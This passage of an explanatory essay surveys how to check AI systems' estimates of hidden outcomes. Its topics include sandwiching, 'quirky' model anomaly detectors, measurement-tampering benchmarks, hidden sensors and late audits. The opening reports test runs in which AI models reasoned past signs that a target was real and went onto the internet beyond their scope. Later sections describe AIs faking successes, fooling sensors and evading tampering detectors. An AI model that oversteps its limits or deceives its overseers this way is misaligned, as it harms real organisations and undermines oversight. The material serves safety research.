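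The arithmetic is the same as in the lava example. Suppose that finishing an exercise is worth 1 and harming a real organisation is worth −1,000. If p is the probability that the target is real, the expected value of carrying on is 1 − 1,000p. This is positive only when p is below 0.1%, so the agent should carry on only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. If it is 95% sure, the expected value is −49.

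Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so with these figures it was reasonable for the models to begin. They should be judged on how they treated the evidence they met along the way. Once Opus 4.7 had recognised that the system was real, p was far above any sensible threshold. Mythos 5 explained the signs away, according to Anthropic partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. A real computer would have shown the same date. An agent that looks for an interpretation that lets it finish its task is also picking the most favourable of several estimates, and will tend to pick one that errs in its favour.

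An agent that stopped whenever a target looked real would be of little use in realistic tests, which often include lifelike details on purpose. It could instead ask whether it has permission to act on the particular system, which matters whether or not the system is simulated. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly listed what was in scope. But someone has to be there to answer the agent's question, and Anthropic says nobody was watching these runs closely enough to notice the problem at the time.

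### Consequences nobody has thought of

Nobody can answer this question for the very distant effects of an action. Greaves's defence of ignoring such effects applies only when we have no reason to expect them to favour one option over another. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that in much of what altruists do, there are reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. He concluded that someone who wants the best outcome for everyone, over the whole future, often can't rank one strategy above another.

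DiGiovanni's argument starts from *unawareness*. Any list of possible futures needs a final entry for everything nobody has thought of. We can't assume the missing possibilities balance out, or that they resemble the ones on the list, because people discover possibilities through their own interests, reading and acquaintances. We also understand the listed futures only in outline. He therefore represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, and counts one strategy as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

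He applies this to research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems that might work against the people using them. The table shows two of his calculations. All the figures are guesses, and the two calculations differ only in the figure for how good the future would be if well-meaning people controlled it.

| Who or what shapes the future | Change in probability due to the research | Value, first calculation | Value, second calculation |
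|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with unwanted goals | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Well-meaning people | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

DiGiovanni considers both values plausible, so on his view the research is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Averaging the two calculations would give a definite answer, but he objects that the weights would be arbitrary.

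The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited replies to this argument during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Some critics hold that a person's probabilities should always be single numbers, which would give every strategy a best guess to act on. But whether the research is judged good or harmful would still depend on choosing 2.0 over 0.2. Others say that if new discoveries keep pointing in one direction, we should adjust our estimates in that direction and will no longer be clueless. DiGiovanni agrees that discoveries should change our estimates but sees no way to determine by how much.

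Another objection is that nobody can say where understanding becomes too coarse to justify a best guess. This seems to me the better reply in practice, because the argument depends on how wide the ranges are, and people can sometimes narrow them. DiGiovanni says only that we should suspend judgement about what impartial altruism recommends, which leaves other reasons for acting. In his follow-up, *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), he looks for a way to choose even if the argument is right.

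A system can sometimes rank its options even when it has only a range of probabilities. Suppose Alice's robot can only estimate that the chance of lava is between 3% and 10%. Crossing the patch is worth 6.8 at 3% and 4 at 10%, while the detour is worth 5, so neither is better across the whole range. But asking Alice is worth 6.9 at 3% and 6.7 at 10%, and it is better than both at every probability in the range. DiGiovanni accepts that probabilities can usually be estimated precisely enough for ordinary decisions. His argument is about strategies whose value depends on the whole future, where the system has no one to ask.

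## How can estimates of hidden value be checked against what people are known to want?

Alice wants to know whether her robot's estimate of a 5% chance of lava is any good. This is hard to check, because people need estimates of hidden value precisely where they don't know the truth. Researchers therefore use cases where somebody does know the truth, withhold it from the system or its evaluator, and then compare the estimates with it.

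Testing estimates of hidden value against what people want requires goals that hardly anyone disputes, such as keeping a diamond or not losing backups. Otherwise, a wrong answer might reflect a different view of what is good rather than a poor estimate. The test also requires some reason to think that the method will make similar errors in cases where nobody knows the right answer.

### Putting the AI between novices and experts

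*Sandwiching* places an AI system between evaluators who can't judge its work unaided and experts who can. The evaluators judge the work using the method under test, such as a simulation of the consequences, and the experts' verdicts serve as the ground truth. Suppose unaided evaluators judge 60% of programs correctly and experts judge 95% correctly. If the method raises the evaluators to 81%, it closes 21 points of the 35-point gap, or 60%.

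Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF had much the same structure. The evaluators were hurried, and the researchers had the correct answers. Without those answers, the researchers would have seen only that approval went up.

Passing the test shows that people can use the method to reach expert verdicts on consequences that experts understand. The test doesn't cover consequences that the experts also miss. If both groups miss a memory fault, the method isn't penalized for overlooking it. An AI that simply predicts the experts' conclusions would also pass.

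Success with hurried readers is weak evidence about the drone operator who can't read point clouds, because they fall short for different reasons. Another hour would let a hurried reader check an answer, but it wouldn't help the operator.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can also fit a method on easy cases, where people can supply reliable labels, and test it on hard cases whose answers they have withheld. Developers face a similar situation when their system starts doing work they can't follow.

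Mallen and colleagues ran such a check with their "quirky" models, which answered correctly for Alice and made systematic mistakes for Bob. Their detector for Bob's hard questions had an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have been responding to his name. EleutherAI, the research group behind the models, later made that shortcut harder to use by retraining a newer model, Mistral 7B, with many different names in each role. The researchers fitted the detectors on only a few of the names in Alice's role, and none of those names appeared in the test.

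The original alarm did significantly worse under these conditions. The best replacement measured how far the model's internal activity departed from its usual pattern, and averaged 0.87 over ten sets of questions. A detector that could also examine the whole batch of unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94.

The scores behind these averages varied widely. Both detectors scored at least 0.988 on most of the sets, but neither was reliable on science questions or sentiment judgments. In the science set, "true" was the correct answer to over 95% of the easy questions and "false" to over 95% of the hard ones. A detector fitted on the easy questions could flag the hard ones as unusual for that reason alone. Easy cases can differ from hard ones in ways unrelated to difficulty, and a developer who lacks the answers to the hard cases might never notice.

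The detectors also transferred poorly between models. When EleutherAI repeated the work with Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors did much worse on everything except arithmetic, even though the model had learned to make Bob's mistakes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks. They think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low.

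So a pass shows that a method can work at one step up in difficulty, for one model and one kind of mistake. The researchers also chose the mistakes and trained the model to make them. A system that had found its own way to mislead people might work quite differently internally.

### Telling real successes from faked ones

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond problem studied by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) into a test with four datasets. Each example has several automatic checks, or sensors, and a true outcome that the researchers withhold.

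| Dataset | True outcome | Sensors | How every sensor can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program leaves a diamond in a list that represents the vault | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | The program swaps the diamond for a hard rock and rewrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | A company in a story really meets its profit target | An auditor's findings from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI in the story plans to forge the evidence |
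| Text properties | A text meets the last condition in a list of editing rules | Three properties that the last rule would add to the text | Other rules add similar properties |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The program's test results | A wrong program passes every test |

For example, a program that should add two numbers might double the first one instead. If the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, it passes both.

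Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the sensors always match the truth, and a larger *untrusted* part, where they sometimes don't. The diamond set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, the diamond is gone but all three sensors indicate that it is there. A model first learns to predict the sensors. The task is then to turn it into a detector of fake successes without labels for the fakes. The detector's score is its AUROC for telling real successes from fake ones, and a probe trained on the withheld truth shows how high a score is possible.

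Roger and colleagues compared simple baselines with four methods:

- *Evidence of tampering.* When the sensors disagree with each other, something has probably interfered with one of them. A probe learns to separate these cases from the trusted ones, in the hope that successful tampering resembles failed tampering.
- *Dirtiness.* A probe learns to separate trusted successes from untrusted apparent successes. Fakes may look less like the trusted cases than real successes do.
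- *Concept erasure.* The researchers remove from the model's internal activity the direction that indicates whether all the sensors are positive. They then train a probe on the trusted cases, so it has to use some other signal, possibly the diamond itself.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning.* The model keeps learning to predict each sensor on all the data. But the researchers leave out the untrusted apparent successes when they train it to predict whether every sensor will be positive.

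| Dataset | Size of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 350 million parameters | All four methods beat the baselines; exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 |
| Generated stories | 1.4 billion | Evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
| Text properties | 7 billion | Evidence of tampering and dirtiness beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
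| Function correctness | 2 billion | None of the four improved on the baselines |

The paper's results section says that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamonds, but its summary and discussion say that the best methods nearly matched it. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, which led Roger and colleagues to conclude that the method probably doesn't work for the reason they had in mind.

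In one variant of the stories, the researchers added a statement about whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The tampering probe failed on this variant, and Roger and colleagues suggest that it had learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence instead of whether there was any tampering. If so, training had produced an evaluation simulator rather than an honest reporter, and this variant made the difference visible. Training a whole model on the same labels, instead of a probe, worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

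These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were small even by 2023 standards. They probably also somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Roger and colleagues used the withheld labels to choose which methods to present in the main part of the paper. A developer without the labels couldn't have made that choice. In the stories, the "truth" is GPT-4's answer to a question about a plan that nobody carries out, so a high score means agreement with GPT-4.

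The most important omission from the datasets is tampering by an AI that has learned to avoid detection. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering in advance. If developers penalized an AI whenever a detector flagged its actions, training would favour any tampering that the detector missed. Roger and colleagues recommend testing this with systems trained to escape detection.

### Sensors the system doesn't know about

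Suppose the vault's owner hides a scale under the pedestal, never mentions it to the AI and never uses it in training. An AI selected in training for good camera footage has no reason to fool the scale. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera, the scale will show the missing weight.

Passing the check shows that a measurement the system wasn't optimizing agrees with the ones it was optimizing. This is stronger evidence the more differently the two sensors work. A second camera beside the first adds little because one screen would hide the diamond from both. A scale is better, though it wouldn't detect a counterfeit of the right weight.

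ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers how this could fail. An AI might notice the hidden sensor, or guess its location from the owner's past behavior. If people use the hidden sensors when they answer training questions, a reporter could learn to predict all the readings and then answer as a person who had seen them would. This might not be much harder than predicting what one camera shows.

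A more ambitious proposal is to train a model to predict what a sensor *would* show if someone installed it in a given place, and then query the model about thousands of imaginary sensors. But developers can train such a model only on sensors they have built. If the model can detect that no sensor exists at the given place, it may infer that something odd has happened to the data, and its prediction could be meaningless. And if the vault's AI would find and disable any new sensor, the model may be correct to predict a false reading.

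People could also wait until the AI has finished and then run a new experiment, perhaps with an X-ray machine. They might call a vault suspicious if some short sequence of actions produces alarming results. ARC replies with an example in which an AI that tampers for 10N + 100 steps leaves a deception that takes N steps to undo. The deception takes 10 steps to expose after 200 steps of tampering, and 300 after 3,100. But anyone could produce alarming results in an untouched vault by tampering with it for 200 steps and then exposing the deception in 10. That is fewer than 300 steps, so the heavily altered vault would look safer than the untouched one.

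ARC claims only that these failures are possible, and gives no estimate of how likely they are. A more ordinary problem is that a hidden sensor loses value when developers keep using it. Suppose they think their training method is equally likely to be good or bad:

| Training method | Produces an honest system | Produces one that fools only the camera | Produces one that fools the scale too |
|---|---|---|---|
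| Good | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Bad | 10% | 70% | 20% |

If the first system the developers train passes the scale test, there is an 82% chance that it is honest. If the first one fails and they train another in the same way, a system that passes has only a 50% chance of being honest, because the failure suggests that the method is bad. After three failures, the chance is 34%. By then the developers have been searching for something that passes the test. They would do better to change the training method after a failure and to keep some other sensor in reserve.

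### Auditing the evaluator

Some hidden outcomes come to light eventually. In a *late audit*, developers wait for the truth about a sample of cases and measure how often the evaluator was wrong. They can then correct its other reports. Let FP be the share of real failures that the evaluator reports as successes, and FN the share of real successes that it reports as failures. If the actual success rate is s, the reported rate is

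q = s(1 − FN) + (1 − s)FP

and solving for s gives

s = (q − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

Suppose an evaluator reports 80% success, and the audit finds a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 5%. Actual success is then (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.35), or about 77%. If further training teaches the system to produce more convincing failures and raises the false positive rate to 60%, actual success at the same reported 80% is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.65), or about 57%. A developer who kept using the old audit would still estimate it at 77%.

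The correction also becomes more sensitive to audit errors as the evaluator gets worse. If the audit underestimates the false positive rate by 5 percentage points, the 77% estimate should be 75%. In the case with a 60% false positive rate, the same error means the 57% estimate should be 50%. When FP and FN add up to 100%, the report contains no information about success and the formula divides by zero.

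Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied this correction during training. Their agent, UI-TARS, operates a computer by clicking and typing. A second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, looks at the last screenshot and decides whether the agent has done the task. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to measure the evaluator's errors against correct labels. In training, they replaced each verdict of 1 or 0 with

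(verdict − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

If 30% of failed tasks are reported as successes and 5% of completed tasks are reported as failures, a reported success would earn 1.08 and a reported failure −0.46. A completed task then earns an average of 0.95 × 1.08 − 0.05 × 0.46, or about 1, and a failed task earns an average of about 0.

The table gives success rates for agents trained separately on each operating system.

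| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Corrected verdicts also did better, by 1.4 to 2 points, when a single agent learned all three systems. According to the paper's conclusion, uncorrected verdicts slightly lowered performance on OSWorld, but its results show a large gain.

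It is not clear why the correction should help. If the error rates are fixed, the average uncorrected verdict is FP + (1 − FP − FN)s, which rises with the actual success rate s, so the same agent ranks best with or without the correction. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such rescaling makes no difference to their type of training on average, although it can affect how stable the training is. This effect on stability may explain the gains, but they could also be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because the paper gives no error ranges for the success rates.

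A correction would matter much more if the evaluator's errors depended on what the agent does. Suppose the evaluator wrongly fails 5% of the tasks that each of two agents completes. The careful agent completes 70% of its tasks, and the evaluator passes 30% of its failures, so its reported success is 75.5%. The other completes only 57%, but its final screens are so convincing that the evaluator passes 60% of its failures, and its reported success is 80%. Correcting both figures with the careful agent's error rates gives 70% and 77%, so the worse agent still ranks higher. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates may drift as the agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for different kinds of task. Developers would also need to repeat the audit on the newly trained agent.

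The sample has to be random, because complaints reveal only the failures that somebody noticed, and a good deception keeps people from noticing. Even a random sample can miss rare harms. If an assistant deletes someone's backups in 1 out of 100 cases, an audit of 300 cases has about a 5% chance of finding none. An audit after a month also misses later harms, such as a dishwasher breaking down after a year.

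So a good audit shows how far to trust the evaluator's average for the audited system and kinds of outcome, but not which of the unaudited successes are false.

### Checks that need no answer key

Developers can find some bad estimates without knowing the truth in any particular case. An estimator is *calibrated* if, for example, the things it rates as 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Measuring calibration normally requires outcomes, but developers can test part of it before the outcomes are known. If a calibrated estimator retains its earlier information, its forecasts should not fall on average as it gets more. Suppose a world model gives newly bought dishwashers a 90% chance of lasting two years, and six months later gives the same machines an average of 75%. With enough dishwashers, this gap reveals a fault in the forecasts before any machine is two years old.

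Consistency checks compare estimates with each other. The probabilities that the diamond is in the vault and that it isn't should add up to 1. A user's estimated loss from deleted backups shouldn't depend on how the question is worded. If the estimates rank outcome A above B and B above C, they should also rank A above C. An estimator that breaks these rules must be wrong somewhere.

An estimator that satisfies these consistency constraints may still be wrong everywhere. After the diamond is stolen behind the screen, an evaluation simulator would give a 99% chance that the diamond is in the vault, a 1% chance that it is gone, and a 99% chance that the owner still has something to protect. These answers are consistent because they describe what a sensible but deceived person would believe.

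One of EleutherAI's detectors looked for Bob-like answers by measuring how much the model's answers shifted when the researchers rephrased the question. Its average AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. This makes sense because Bob applies the same faulty method every time, so his mistakes can be as consistent as Alice's correct answers.

Calibration has a similar weakness. If 80% of installations succeed, an estimator that gives every installation an 80% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish failures from successes. It could still help decide whether to audit the whole batch, but not choose between two logs.

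### Whose answer counts as correct?

All of these tests compare an estimate with what people want, but people don't always want the same thing. Suppose an assistant deletes old backups to free disk space. Of 100 users, 60 are glad to have the space and value the outcome at 2, while 40 lose something they needed and value it at −6. The correct answer is "good" if the test uses the majority's verdict, but "bad" if it uses the average value, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2. Using the average also assumes that one person's −6 is comparable with another's, which data about their choices cannot establish without further assumptions.

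When the consequences fall on one person, the sensible standard is usually that person's own verdict. The assistant is working on her disk, so what the other 99 users think is only evidence about what she would say. When the consequences fall on everyone, a test can score how well the estimator predicts the disagreement, for example by squaring the difference between the predicted probability of approval and each person's answer, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for objection. If 60 of the 100 users approve, an estimator that predicts a 60% chance of approval has an average penalty of 0.24, while one that predicts certain approval has a penalty of 0.40. This score doesn't settle whether the assistant should delete the backups, but it penalizes an estimator that ignores the 40 people who object.

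Disagreement between experts also limits how high an estimator should score. Suppose two experts judge whether programs are safe and agree on 80% of them. If they are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, each is right about 89% of the time. An estimator that was always right would therefore match each expert on about 89% of the programs. If an estimator matches one expert 95% of the time, it has learned some of her mistakes, and a test that used only her verdicts would rank it above the one that was always right.

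People also change their minds. When the diner learns how she got her table, only her information changes, so her later verdict is the right one to test an estimate against. Other changes are harder to classify. Some of the users who lowered their ratings in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study had discovered an error, but others may only have reacted to being asked twice. If the system has changed what someone wants, testing against their later verdict would reward the system for doing so.

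Researchers can deal with some of this by deciding in advance whose verdict counts, what that person must know when giving it, and when they will give it. They can also record why people changed their answers and score the estimates against both the earlier and the later ones. An estimator that predicts what a user will say once she knows the facts should do well on the diner under the later verdict and badly under the earlier one. For the addict who wants both the drug and to be rid of the habit, two answers would still be defensible, and a single accuracy figure would depend on which one the researchers recorded.
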